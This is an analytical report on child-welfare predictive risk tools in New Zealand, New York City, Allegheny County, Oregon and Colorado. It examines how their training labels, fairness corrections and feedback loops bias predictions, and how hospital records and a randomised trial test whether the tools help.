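| New Zealand's 2012 model | In early childhood, before any report | Substantiated maltreatment by about age five | Feasibility study; plan to score at birth set aside by 2016 |
| New York City's "severe harm" model | Day 7 of an investigation | Substantiated severe-harm allegation within two years | In use in May 2025 |
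| Allegheny County, first version | When a report arrives | New report within two years if screened out; placement within two years if screened in | Replaced in late 2018 |
| Allegheny County, later versions | When a report arrives | Placement within two years | In use |
| Oregon's Safety at Screening tool | When a report arrives | Placement within two years if investigated; new investigation within two years if not | Withdrawn in 2022 |

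### New Zealand's plan to score children at birth

New Zealand's government wanted to offer help to families before anyone had harmed a child. In 2012, a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan tested whether welfare benefit and child protection records could identify the children most likely to have a substantiated finding in their first years. According to Keddell's (2016) summary in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, 48% of children in the highest-scoring tenth had a substantiated finding within five years. The highest-scoring fifth accounted for 44% of all substantiated maltreatment in that period.

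A second study, from 2015, covered all births instead of only families on benefits, and added the parents' criminal sentences to the data. Of the 5% of children with the highest scores, 31.6% had a substantiated finding by age five. This figure may be lower partly because findings are probably rarer among families who do not receive benefits.

The second team also tried health records, including hospital admissions of siblings for intentional injuries, but left them out because they did not improve accuracy. The team measured accuracy by how well the model predicted substantiation. If some injured children reach a hospital without the agency ever making a finding, hospital records could help predict maltreatment without improving predictions of substantiation. The three strongest predictors in the final model were time on a benefit, a parent's own childhood contact with the agency, and findings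 about other children in the family, the last two of which come from the agency's files.

Keddell, a social work lecturer, objects to the label because of surveillance bias against poor families and families already in contact with public services, and because workers disagree about what counts as maltreatment. In one study, social workers' general attitudes to removing children predicted whether they would substantiate the same invented case. Keddell also cites another critic, Gillingham, who argues that the model can only work if substantiation accurately represents actual abuse.

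The label also covers very different events. New Zealand's agency received 146,657 notifications in a year and made 19,623 substantiated findings, of which 30% concerned physical or sexual abuse. The rest concerned neglect or emotional abuse, which are defined more vaguely. Keddell argues that the risk factors for different kinds of maltreatment will cancel each other out, leaving factors such as contact with government agencies. But a factor would cancel out only if it raised the risk of one kind and lowered the risk of another, which is probably uncommon. More likely, the model would mostly predict the most common findings and do badly on rarer ones such as sexual abuse.

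The developers acknowledged that their data were biased by who gets reported. Keddell replies that they left out inconsistency in the substantiation findings, and that the difference between the label and actual abuse is a reason not to score individual children. Officials had also suggested using the model to plan services for neighbourhoods. Differences between individual workers would partly average out in a neighbourhood's total, but differences between offices would remain.

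A government working group lacked "sufficient certainty" that the benefits of scoring every baby would outweigh the risks, so it set the plan aside. In May 2016, officials were still testing the model as an aid for staff who receive reports.

### New York City's severe-harm model

New York's child protection agency chose to predict a narrower kind of substantiation. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) describes a model that the agency runs seven days into an investigation. The model predicts whether a worker will substantiate a new allegation of severe harm to the child within two years of the investigation's start. The agency trained and tested it on about 200,000 children whose investigations ended in 2013 or 2014. The roughly 200 predictors included earlier investigations and findings, the current allegations, workers' safety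 ratings, the ages of the mother and siblings, and the family's community district.

Restricting the label to severe harm removes many of the vaguest findings. A serious injury is also harder to overlook than neglect and more likely to leave evidence. But a positive label still depends on a new report, an investigation and a worker's finding.

In the data, 5.7% of the children got the label. At the threshold that Weiner and Chor use as an example, the model flags half of these children (a true positive rate of 0.5) and 12% of the others (a false positive rate of 0.12). For 10,000 investigated children, that gives:

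| | Later gets the label | Does not get the label | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 285 | 1,132 | 1,417 |
| Not flagged | 285 | 8,298 | 8,583 |
| All | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,417 children the model flags, 285 later get the label, or about one in five, compared with about one in thirty of the children it does not flag. The model therefore separates the two groups well, but most of its flags are wrong when judged by the agency's records.

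Some of those flags may be correct. If workers made no false findings and substantiated half of the severe harm in both flagged and unflagged families, about two in five flagged children would suffer severe harm. If workers found a larger share of the harm in families they already knew, part of the model's apparent success would come from predicting where workers look.

The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* draws on documents the outlet obtained from the agency. A high score can send a case to senior specialists, who may tell investigators to interview more relatives, consult the agency's lawyers or refer the family to services. The agency does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers that the model has flagged a case.

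The specialists review 200 to 300 cases a month, which over a year equals 7% to 11% of the 34,260 families the city investigated in 2024. That suggests a stricter threshold than the one in the example, which flags about 14% of children, and a stricter threshold should produce fewer false alarms per flag. Even so, according to the agency's internal audit, the predictions about these cases are "more likely to be incorrect than correct".

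In the same audit, the agency acknowledged that its training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", because it investigates some families at disproportionate rates. It also acknowledged that a poor or biased proxy could misdirect resources and harm families. The audit describes a model that does not use race explicitly but uses geographic variables that can partly stand in for it. Weiner and Chor's earlier list of predictors includes race, so the agency may have removed it since then.

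The agency mainly defends the model by saying that it predicted which past cases would end in severe harm better than the agency's earlier rules did. Those rules selected cases by features such as a child under one year old or a caretaker's drug use. A spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, said that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias and that the agency checks whether the model performs similarly for each racial group. The comparison with the old rules is a fair reason to prefer the model if the agency has to select cases for review. But both checks rely on the agency's own findings, so a model could pass them while repeating any bias in those findings.

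There is no clear sign that the agency has retrained the model. In May 2025, The Markup still described it as based on cases from 2013 and 2014. Kaufman said the agency uses a mix of current and past data to avoid relying on "historical patterns". This could mean that it has added newer cases to the training data, or only that each score uses up-to-date facts about the family. Without retraining, the model still predicts findings made under the evidence standard that New York replaced in 2022. The change in standard may matter less for severe harm than for neglect, because serious injuries often leave strong evidence.

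### Why Allegheny County predicts placement

In Pennsylvania, agencies must investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. Other reports, such as those about truancy, less severe neglect or a parent's drug use, fall into a separate legal category called "general protective services", and county staff can close them without an investigation. Allegheny's tool informs decisions only about reports in this second category, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

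Because of this division, the developers, again led by Vaithianathan, ruled out substantiation as a label. General reports were 83% of the county's total in 2015, and they "do not have a very meaningful definition of substantiated maltreatment", according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The developers also considered deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment, but found only 21 children with such an event more than 50 days after a report, too few to train a model.

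The developers wanted to predict "latent" risk, meaning the harm that a child would suffer if the agency did nothing. Measuring it would require records on a large group of reported children whose families nobody had investigated or helped, and no agency has such records. So the developers built two models. One predicted whether a child would be reported again within two years if screeners closed the first report, and the other predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years if screeners accepted the report. Screeners saw the higher score.

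The county used this version from August 2016 to November 2018 and then dropped the new-report model. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give several reasons:

- A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same issue.
- Reporting is the step with the largest racial disparity, so a model that predicts new reports tends to overrepresent Black children.
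- Screeners often felt that the high-scoring cases did not need an investigation.
- The scores added nothing to the placement scores when the developers compared both with hospital records of injuries.

Dropping the new-report model removed a label that depends directly on who calls the hotline, but the remaining label, placement, depends on more of the agency's own decisions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) responds to the objection that the tool merely predicts what the child welfare system will do. It argues that placement is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides it and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers.

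A judge can refuse a removal that the agency requests, which should prevent some false positives. But no judge hears about a child whose report a screener closed or whose case an investigator dismissed, so court review doesn't catch harm that the agency misses. The Michigan study also found a racial gap in placements among children with the same measured potential for maltreatment, even though placements usually need a court's approval. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that a placement model may predict the system's response instead of the underlying danger.

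In the developers' test data, the second version of Allegheny's model put about a quarter of reports in its highest-risk category, and just under half of those reports involved a child who was later placed. The corresponding share for New York's model is one in five. This difference doesn't show that Allegheny's model is better, because Allegheny counted a high-risk rating as correct if any child in the report was placed, and placement was more common there than substantiated severe harm was in New York.

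Allegheny's model is trained to predict placement, but substantiation still affects its scores through the predictors. The second version counts earlier substantiated allegations about children named in the report. Under state rules, the county also generally erases an unsubstantiated report after one year and 120 days, and a substantiated one after five years and 120 days. If two families each had one report two years ago and a worker substantiated only one of the reports, the model can use only that one.

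### Oregon's fairness correction

Oregon's Department of Human Services based its Safety at Screening tool on the first version of Allegheny's. The department trained two models, one on investigated reports and one on the rest, to avoid mixing outcomes that followed an investigation with outcomes that did not. Screeners saw two scores for each child, both on a scale of 1 to 4.

The department argued that leaving race out of the data would not remove racial bias, because other features, such as the number of past reports, can reveal race. It kept race as a predictor and set a separate threshold for each racial group, so that the same predicted probability could lead to different scores for different groups.

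It aimed for "error rate balance". For each group, analysts calculated the false negative rate (among children who were later removed, the share the tool had not rated high-risk) and the false positive rate (among children who were not removed, the share the tool had rated high-risk). They then compared each rate between every pair of groups, dividing the smaller value by the larger. The balance is the lowest of these ratios, so 1 means that all groups have the same error rates.

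The department's November 2019 report gives the following error rates for the placement model. The report abbreviates the group names, and the abbreviations presumably stand for the names below.

| Group | Missed removals, before | Missed removals, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 36% | 29% | 15% | 21% |
| Hispanic | 29% | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| Native American | 24% | 30% | 34% | 27% |
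| White or Asian | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |

The balance rose from 0.43 to 0.76, while overall accuracy fell only from 81% to 79%. Most of the improvement came from the false alarm rate for Native American children, which had been more than twice the rate for Black children. The tool also flagged children more often in general, and its overall false alarm rate rose from 17% to 21%.

All of these errors are errors against the agency's later decisions. If staff removed children from one group too readily, the corrected tool would treat the unnecessary removals as cases it should have predicted. Equal error rates on a biased label can even require a worse tool. In the earlier example of differential misclassification, 120 of the 160 substantiations in Group A were correct, as were 140 of the 220 in Group B. Suppose a perfect tool flags exactly the 200 maltreated children among the 1,000 in each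 group. An analyst who checked it against the records would find these errors:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases that the tool misses | 40 of 160 (25%) | 80 of 220 (36%) |
| Children without a recorded case whom it flags | 80 of 840 (9.5%) | 60 of 780 (7.7%) |

The tool appears to miss too many cases in Group B, so a correction would lower that group's threshold. But the tool already flags every maltreated child, so each additional flag would fall on a child who was not maltreated. The correction would add the workers' bias to a tool that did not have it.

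Oregon's original model showed the same pattern, with slightly more missed removals and slightly fewer false alarms for Black children than for White or Asian children. Other things could explain these differences. But the correction led the tool to flag more Black children. Whether that protected them or exposed them to needless investigations depends on whether the past removals were justified. The corrected tool flagged Native American children less often, which raises the same question in reverse.

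The department also judged whether an investigation had been worthwhile by whether the child was later removed. Of the 21,625 children in its data with the lowest placement score, screeners had sent about 7,353 to investigation, and only about 216 of the 21,625 were later removed. The department saw these investigations as a chance to save effort. Some may have led to services or uncovered maltreatment that did not require removal, but neither outcome would count under this label.

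Oregon withdrew the tool in 2022.

### What an independent audit found in Allegheny

*The Devil is in the Details* reports an audit of Allegheny's tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organisation. The county gave the auditors its model weights and records of reports from 2010 to 2014, which were nearly the same as the data used for the tool's second version. This let them recalculate the scores and retrain the model with some features removed.

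One of their main findings concerns how the county turns children's scores into household ratings. The model scores each child from 1 to 20, and the county rates the household by its highest-scoring child. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of children. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one score in that range, though the real chance is lower because siblings share much of their family's history. Black and non-Black children received most individual scores at similar rates, but the tool rated 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

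An earlier analysis by Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that the tool flagged two-thirds of Black children and half of other children for investigation, according to WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking*. These figures are higher than the ACLU's because the two studies counted different things.

The ACLU's auditors also examined features that record past contact with public systems. Somebody had a juvenile probation record in 27% of the reports about Black households, compared with 9% of the others. When the auditors retrained the model without probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but it rated noticeably fewer of the affected families high-risk. Removing the data on mental health and addiction services also made little difference to the AUC. Some of the remaining features can never change, such as whether any member of the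 household has ever been in the county jail, which was true for 65% of Black households and 40% of the others.

These results are a strong reason to remove the probation features, because the county would lose almost nothing even by its own measure. They are less informative about the label, because all the retrained models still predicted placement, and a gap in scores could reflect biased placements, real differences in danger, or both. The auditors declined to judge whether the tool was accurate or fair. They questioned whether "accuracy" means much when the tool predicts the agency's own actions and also influences them.

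### When a tool affects its own training data

An agency that retrains its tool will eventually train it on cases that the tool helped to decide. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 reports a year, and 150 of the children in each group have been maltreated. Screeners have no useful information for telling reports within a group apart, so they choose at random within each group. They investigate 450 reports in Group A and 550 in Group B, and the investigators always find the truth. The developers code every uninvestigated report as a 0. Each year the agency retrains the model and moves 50 investigations from the group with the lower predicted risk to the other.

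| Year | Investigated, Group A | Investigated, Group B | Recorded rate, Group A | Recorded rate, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 550 | 6.75% | 8.25% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 350 | 650 | 5.25% | 9.75% |

The true rate of maltreatment is 15% in both groups throughout. The model predicts more maltreatment in Group B each year because the agency looks there more often, which it does because of the model's earlier predictions. Testing the predictions against the new records would seem to confirm them.

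This drift depends on coding uninvestigated reports as zeros. If the developers trained only on investigated reports, they would find a rate of 15% in both groups every year, and the agency would have no reason to move investigations between them. Allegheny trained its second version only on accepted reports. This gives only partial protection, because placement within two years can follow from a later report, and the tool may influence whether a screener accepts that report.

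A successful tool can bias its training data in the opposite direction. If high scores bring families help that prevents a placement, the next model trained on those records will underestimate the risk to similar families. The two effects could partly cancel out, and researchers could not tell from the agency's records alone how large either one was.

A tool's scores can affect its later scores even without retraining. Oregon's tool used the number of a family's recent reports that screeners had sent to investigation, and Allegheny's second version counts recent case openings. If a high score leads to an investigation and the agency opens a case, the next report about that family can receive a higher score even if nothing at home has changed.

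How strong these effects are depends on who sees the score and whether they act on it. In Allegheny, screeners see it but investigators and caseworkers do not, so it can't directly influence a decision to remove a child. It does influence which children reach an investigator. The county's evaluation found that high-scoring reports became more likely to be investigated and low-scoring ones less likely. Supervisors often overrule the tool. Under the first version, they accepted only 61% of the reports it marked for mandatory investigation. In 2019, the county considered giving the score to investigators' supervisors and recognised the risk of "reinforcing our own system behavior". According to its 2024 review, investigators still do not see the score.

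Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, also found that scores had limited influence. In transcripts of their discussions, caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past, and were unlikely to change a decision to match it. Feedback should therefore be weaker than in the example above, where the agency follows the model automatically, and may be concentrated among very high and low scores.

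New York's tool could also affect its own label, because the extra interviews and expert consultations that follow a high score can produce the evidence needed for a substantiated finding. If specialists also review the family's next investigation, a worker may be able to prove severe harm that would have gone unproved in an unflagged family. The agency has not studied how the reviews affect cases, and Kaufman said an experiment to measure this would not be feasible. Without an estimate of that effect, developers who retrain the model cannot remove it from the new labels.

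Most of the training data these agencies have described predate their tools. Allegheny's second version used outcomes up to 31 July 2016, and the county introduced the first version in August 2016. New York's cases date from 2013 and 2014, with two years of follow-up, and the agency launched its model in 2018. Any bias in these models therefore came from decisions people made without the tools.

Keeping old training data avoids feedback, but the data go out of date. Allegheny had to drop most of its mental health features from the second version because the way agencies recorded diagnoses had changed since the training period. Laws and screening policies also change, so most agencies will eventually have a good reason to retrain.

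One set of cases in Allegheny could help detect feedback. The county must investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool does not influence whether those reports reach an investigator. If the relationship between a family's history and later placement changed for general reports but not for the mandatory ones, the tool would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the mandatory reports allege more serious harm and make up less than a fifth of the total. Many families with mandatory reports also have general reports, and the tool does influence whether those are investigated.

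## Hospital records and field trials as outside checks

Hospital and death records test a risk model more independently than the agency's own records do, because a child with a broken arm usually goes to hospital whether or not a screener accepted a report about the family. If high-scoring children suffer more injuries and deaths than low-scoring ones, the score contains some information about harm, even though developers trained the model to predict something else.

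### Do high scores go with injuries and deaths?

In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues tested Allegheny County's placement model, which Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein had built, against hospital records. They linked county records on 47,305 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016 to the records of Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, then compared the 5% of children with the highest scores to the half with the lowest.

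| Reason for the hospital encounter | Highest-scoring 5%, per 100 children | Lowest-scoring half, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The scores were not associated with cancer, which served as a placebo because poor parenting does not cause it. High-scoring families are therefore probably not just families who live near this hospital. The placebo is less helpful for minor injuries, because nearly every family takes a child with cancer to hospital, but families differ in whether they go to an emergency department with a sprained wrist.

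The low-scoring group is ten times as large as the high-scoring group, so a tenfold difference in the rate of abuse injuries does not mean that the model identifies most of the abused children. If the groups contain exactly 5% and 50% of the children, each includes about 47 children with an abuse injury.

The New Zealand study *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* checked a model trained on substantiation against deaths and hospital admissions. The researchers built the model from the records of children born in 2010. They then used it to score the 60,006 children born in 2011 on their likelihood of a substantiated finding by age two (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2018). After the newborn period, the highest-scoring tenth died at 4.8 times the rate of the other children and were twice as likely to go into hospital. For the highest-scoring fifth,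 the ratios were 4.2 and 1.8. The ratios for the top tenth imply that it included about 35% of the children who died and 18% of those who went into hospital.

Comparing these ratios with Allegheny's cannot show which label is better. The New Zealand study compared high-scoring infants with the rest of a national birth cohort, most of whom had not been reported. The children in the Allegheny study had all been reported, so they were more alike to begin with.

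*Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) used 173,044 Danish reports about 90,644 children to predict removal from home within four months, which followed 3.6% of reports. The best model had an AUC above 0.87. Danish agencies do not use such models. The researchers compared its predictions with twenty other outcomes, including criminal charges, mental illness, fractures, tooth decay, school absence and pupils' answers to wellbeing surveys, and found strong correlations with problems in several of these areas.

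They also published how common some problems were among removed children, which gives an idea of the kinds of harm that the label tracks:

| Outcome in 2017 | Not reported that year | Reported, not removed | Reported and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged with an offence | 0.4% | 6.1% | 15.3% |
| Mental illness | 1.5% | 11.9% | 22.5% |
| Fracture | 11.5% | 15.2% | 18.3% |

Removed children were 2.5 times as likely as other reported children to face a criminal charge, but only 1.2 times as likely to have a fracture. These ratios do not adjust for age, and most Danish removals involve teenagers or newborns. A teenager's own offending may also be a reason for the removal, in which case the link with crime is little evidence of how the parents behaved. When the researchers removed the effect of age from the predictions, their conclusions stayed the same. They still warn that they cannot claim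 the model predicts maltreatment, which they never observe.

### How a biased model can pass the test

A correlation with injuries shows that a score is better than chance at finding children in danger, but the score can still have a large bias between groups. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 reported children, 200 of whom are in danger. Because of biased labels, the model flags twice as many children in Group B as in Group A. Over the following years, 15% of the children in danger and 5% of the others go to hospital with an injury.

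| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger | 200 | 200 |
| Children flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged children in danger | 70 | 120 |
| Injury rate among flagged children | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Injury rate among other children | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Injury rate among all children | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Flagged children have nearly twice the injury rate of other children in both groups, so the model passes the check even when an auditor tests each group separately. Among flagged children, the bias appears only as a difference in injury rates between the groups, 12% versus 11%. An auditor would need about 16,000 flagged children from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

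Grimon and Mills (2026) checked groups separately in *Better Together?*, using hospital records from Colorado and a score trained on placement. Harm rose with the score in each of the main racial, ethnic, gender and income groups. The model in the example would have passed this check, though a score with no information about one of the groups would not.

The bottom row of the table is more useful. The two groups have the same injury rate, yet the model flags one of them twice as often. An auditor could make the same comparison with real data, but it is fair only if hospitals record injuries equally well in both groups and accidents are equally common in both.

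### What hospital records miss

It is not safe to assume that hospital diagnoses of abuse are unbiased or fully independent of child protection records. A diagnosis of abuse is a doctor's judgement, much as a substantiation is a worker's. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites three studies, from 1985 to 2002, which suggest that doctors are more likely to report possible abuse if the child is Black and more likely to overlook it if the child is White. Doctors must also report suspected abuse to the agency, so a diagnosis can be the reason a child has a file there.

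Hospitals also differ in how thoroughly they look for maltreatment. *Recognition of child maltreatment in emergency departments in Europe* surveyed 185 departments, of which 53 said they used a screening tool. Among those that described how they used it, about half screened every child and nearly half screened only children whom staff already suspected of being maltreated. Departments that screen only suspected cases can use the tool to confirm a suspicion, but not to find maltreated children whom staff overlooked.

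Much maltreatment never produces an injury record. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70% of the children had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. Neglect is especially likely to be missing from hospital records. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* reports that a model using only insurance claims to predict abuse and neglect had an AUC of 0.62 and wrongly flagged about nine in ten of the children without the outcome.

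Counting every injury avoids relying on doctors' judgement about abuse, but it includes accidents, which depend on housing, traffic and other conditions. Jeffries, Puls and Hall, in *Racial and ethnic differences in pediatric unintentional injuries requiring hospitalization*, found 6,263 more hospital stays for unintentional injuries among minority children than would have occurred at White children's rates. They point to differences in children's surroundings and add that bias among medical staff may contribute. A score that mostly measured poverty would also predict such injuries, even if it could not tell which poor parents harm their children.

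The agency's own response can also change the hospital records. Foster care separates a child from a violent parent, which would hide some of the risk that a high score correctly predicted. An investigation may instead add to the records, if the investigator sends a child to a doctor who finds an old fracture.

These weaknesses differ from one outcome to another, so agreement between outcomes is stronger evidence than any single result. In Allegheny, children with high scores had more injuries of every kind, including self-harm, which doctors can record without judging the parents. Doctors' prejudices are unlikely to explain all of that, but they could much more plausibly explain part of a gap between racial groups.

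### A randomised trial in Colorado

Even an accurate score may not improve decisions, since workers may ignore it or already have the information it provides. Grimon and Mills tested this in a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Vaithianathan and others at the Centre for Social Data Analytics had developed the scoring tool. Grimon and Mills did not build it, but their trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

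The county's workers met each weekday morning in teams of about five to decide which reports to investigate. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of placement within two years, but only for randomly chosen households. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Using the score was voluntary, and workers wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

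The score was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not take the new allegation into account. Workers could look up almost all of that history themselves.

The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills followed them through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report to avoid counting medical checks that the agency had arranged. They had chosen six outcomes in advance.

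| Hospital outcome | Change when workers could see a score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −21% | 0.07 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions | −13% | 0.11 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | −44% | 0.06 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.14 |

The 21% reduction is a fall from 0.17 injury admissions per child to 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase. None of the six results is significant at the 5% level, but all are in the same direction. An index that averages the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills specified the parts of the index before the trial, but not the index itself. Other ways of combining the outcomes gave similar results.

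Much of the benefit seems to come from a few badly affected children. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 1.5% without the score and about 0.6% with it, a difference of about 20 children. This was the strongest result statistically (p = 0.004), but it was not part of the original plan.

The agency's own data on new reports, by contrast, showed no clear benefit from the tool. New reports fell by only 5%, which could easily be chance. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from educators rose by 7.6%, but neither change was significant. This difference is a good argument for using data from outside the agency to evaluate a tool as well as to train one.

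### How the score helped

The overall rate of investigation did not rise, and workers were about equally likely to investigate a child whatever the score, whether or not they could see it. This may be sensible, because the law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history, and many high-scoring children had recently been investigated.

Workers still seem to have chosen better with the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when workers had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. Children whose reports the team closed also had less harm in later hospital records, although that result falls just short of statistical significance.

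Grimon and Mills think the score freed workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed. When a score was available, the teams mentioned custody and siblings slightly more often in their notes, and used more words about time, such as "new" and "prior". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

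If that explanation is right, the exact score may not have mattered much. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any score would have worked as a reminder to think about family history. For about 11% of the children in the score group, workers tried to look up a score but the system failed to show one. These children did no better than the control group, so trying to look up a score was apparently not enough to improve outcomes.

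### Disparities in the trial

When workers could not see the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls had more hospital-recorded harm than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller when workers could see the score, but the reductions are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test of the four reductions. In the February 2026 version, Grimon and Mills explain that a software command produced that result in error.

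The differences in investigations of Black children are large but rest on very few cases. Among children with below-median scores in the control group, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. When workers had the score, the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the trial, about 4%, were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children. Since siblings share a report and a decision, those 23 children may represent only about ten separate decisions. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate also has wide uncertainty.

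### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills could not base decisions on the score alone, because Colorado law requires workers to investigate some low-scoring reports. Instead, they used the control group to calculate a best case for the score, assuming the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores.

| Workers' actual decision | Decision by score | Outcome in the calculation |
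|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What happened |
| Close | Close | What happened |
| Investigate | Close | What happened, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Close | Investigate | What happened, less an assumed benefit from the investigation |

Because the workers' decisions were nearly unrelated to the score, about 9 in every 100 children would be investigated under either method and 49 under neither. Using the score would replace 21 children whom workers had investigated with 21 whom they had not. The calculation favours the score because it assumes that the 21 who lose their investigation come to no harm.

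Even so, the score alone did no better than workers who could see it, unless an investigation had an implausibly large benefit. This is partly because more than half of the children had no hospital visit after their report, so in the calculation an investigation could not reduce their visits any further. The abstract says that workers with the score would outperform automation, but for child harm the difference is within the margin of error.

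Comparing who gets investigated requires fewer assumptions. Ranking by score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose on their own, without a visibly greater reduction in harm. This is the pattern to expect if the score has label bias against these families, or if its features are more complete for them. It could also reflect a real difference in placement risk that hospital records do not capture.

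Grimon and Mills also considered a rule that would require an investigation of every top-scoring child. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whose reports workers had closed later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with only 0.1 when workers could see the score. Workers who saw the score had apparently found most of the endangered children in this group without a rule, so a mandate would have added many investigations for little gain.

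### Racial gaps in Allegheny

Allegheny has such a rule, though supervisors can overrule it. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after the county introduced its tool in August 2016, excluding reports the county must investigate by law. About half involved a Black child. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that the county paid them to build the tool and that they have interests in a data analytics company.

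Before the tool was introduced, screeners accepted reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving White children. Afterward, this gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap fell from 6.4 points to about 3.3. It fell most, by about two-thirds, among high-scoring reports, where the rule applies. The reduction lasted for those reports, but the overall gap widened again in later years.

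The gap in placements within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. This estimate uses the mandatory reports as a comparison group, so a general change in how the county treated Black families would not count as an effect of the tool. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

The ACLU's audit found that the tool rated Black households high-risk more often than others. That finding can be consistent with these results, because a tool that scores Black households higher can still narrow the gap if screeners had previously favoured investigating Black families by even more. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the rule mainly brought in high-scoring White families whom screeners would have missed. Closed reports that led to a placement within six months became 22% rarer for White children and 11% rarer for Black children.

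However, the scores and the count of missed cases both rely on the agency's placements, so they would hide any bias in those placements, as Oregon's error rates would. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that placement decisions can be biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how biased they are. Their argument is reasonable for a comparison over time, since investigators do not see the score, but it does not show how much of the remaining gap is justified.

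In an earlier study of the same tool, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. The acceptance rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children, but the researchers concluded that the tool had not significantly changed the disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues had almost seven times as many reports, which makes a modest change easier to detect.

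### When the displayed score was wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether screeners notice a tool's mistakes. For more than a year, a fault in Allegheny's software entered zeros for some facts about families, so the score screeners saw was sometimes too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been.

Screeners did not blindly follow the wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they accepted almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They accepted 66% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. Investigations also led to services more often when the displayed score had been too low, which suggests that the screeners' colleagues shared their concern.

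Part of this pattern might come from the recalculation, because by the time the scores were recalculated, the records could name a different alleged perpetrator or include facts that emerged later. If an investigation added information that raised the score, accepted reports would look like cases in which a screener had spotted an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores.

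Screeners could catch this fault by opening the family's records and seeing the earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. Label bias is harder to spot in the records. Suppose past workers were too quick to place children in care when their families had long files. The tool would then score such families too high, but a screener who checked the file would find a long history that seems to confirm the score. Only the call itself could suggest that the score was wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that people can correct a tool's faulty inputs, but it is weak evidence that they can correct what the tool learned from past decisions.

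### How long the influence lasts

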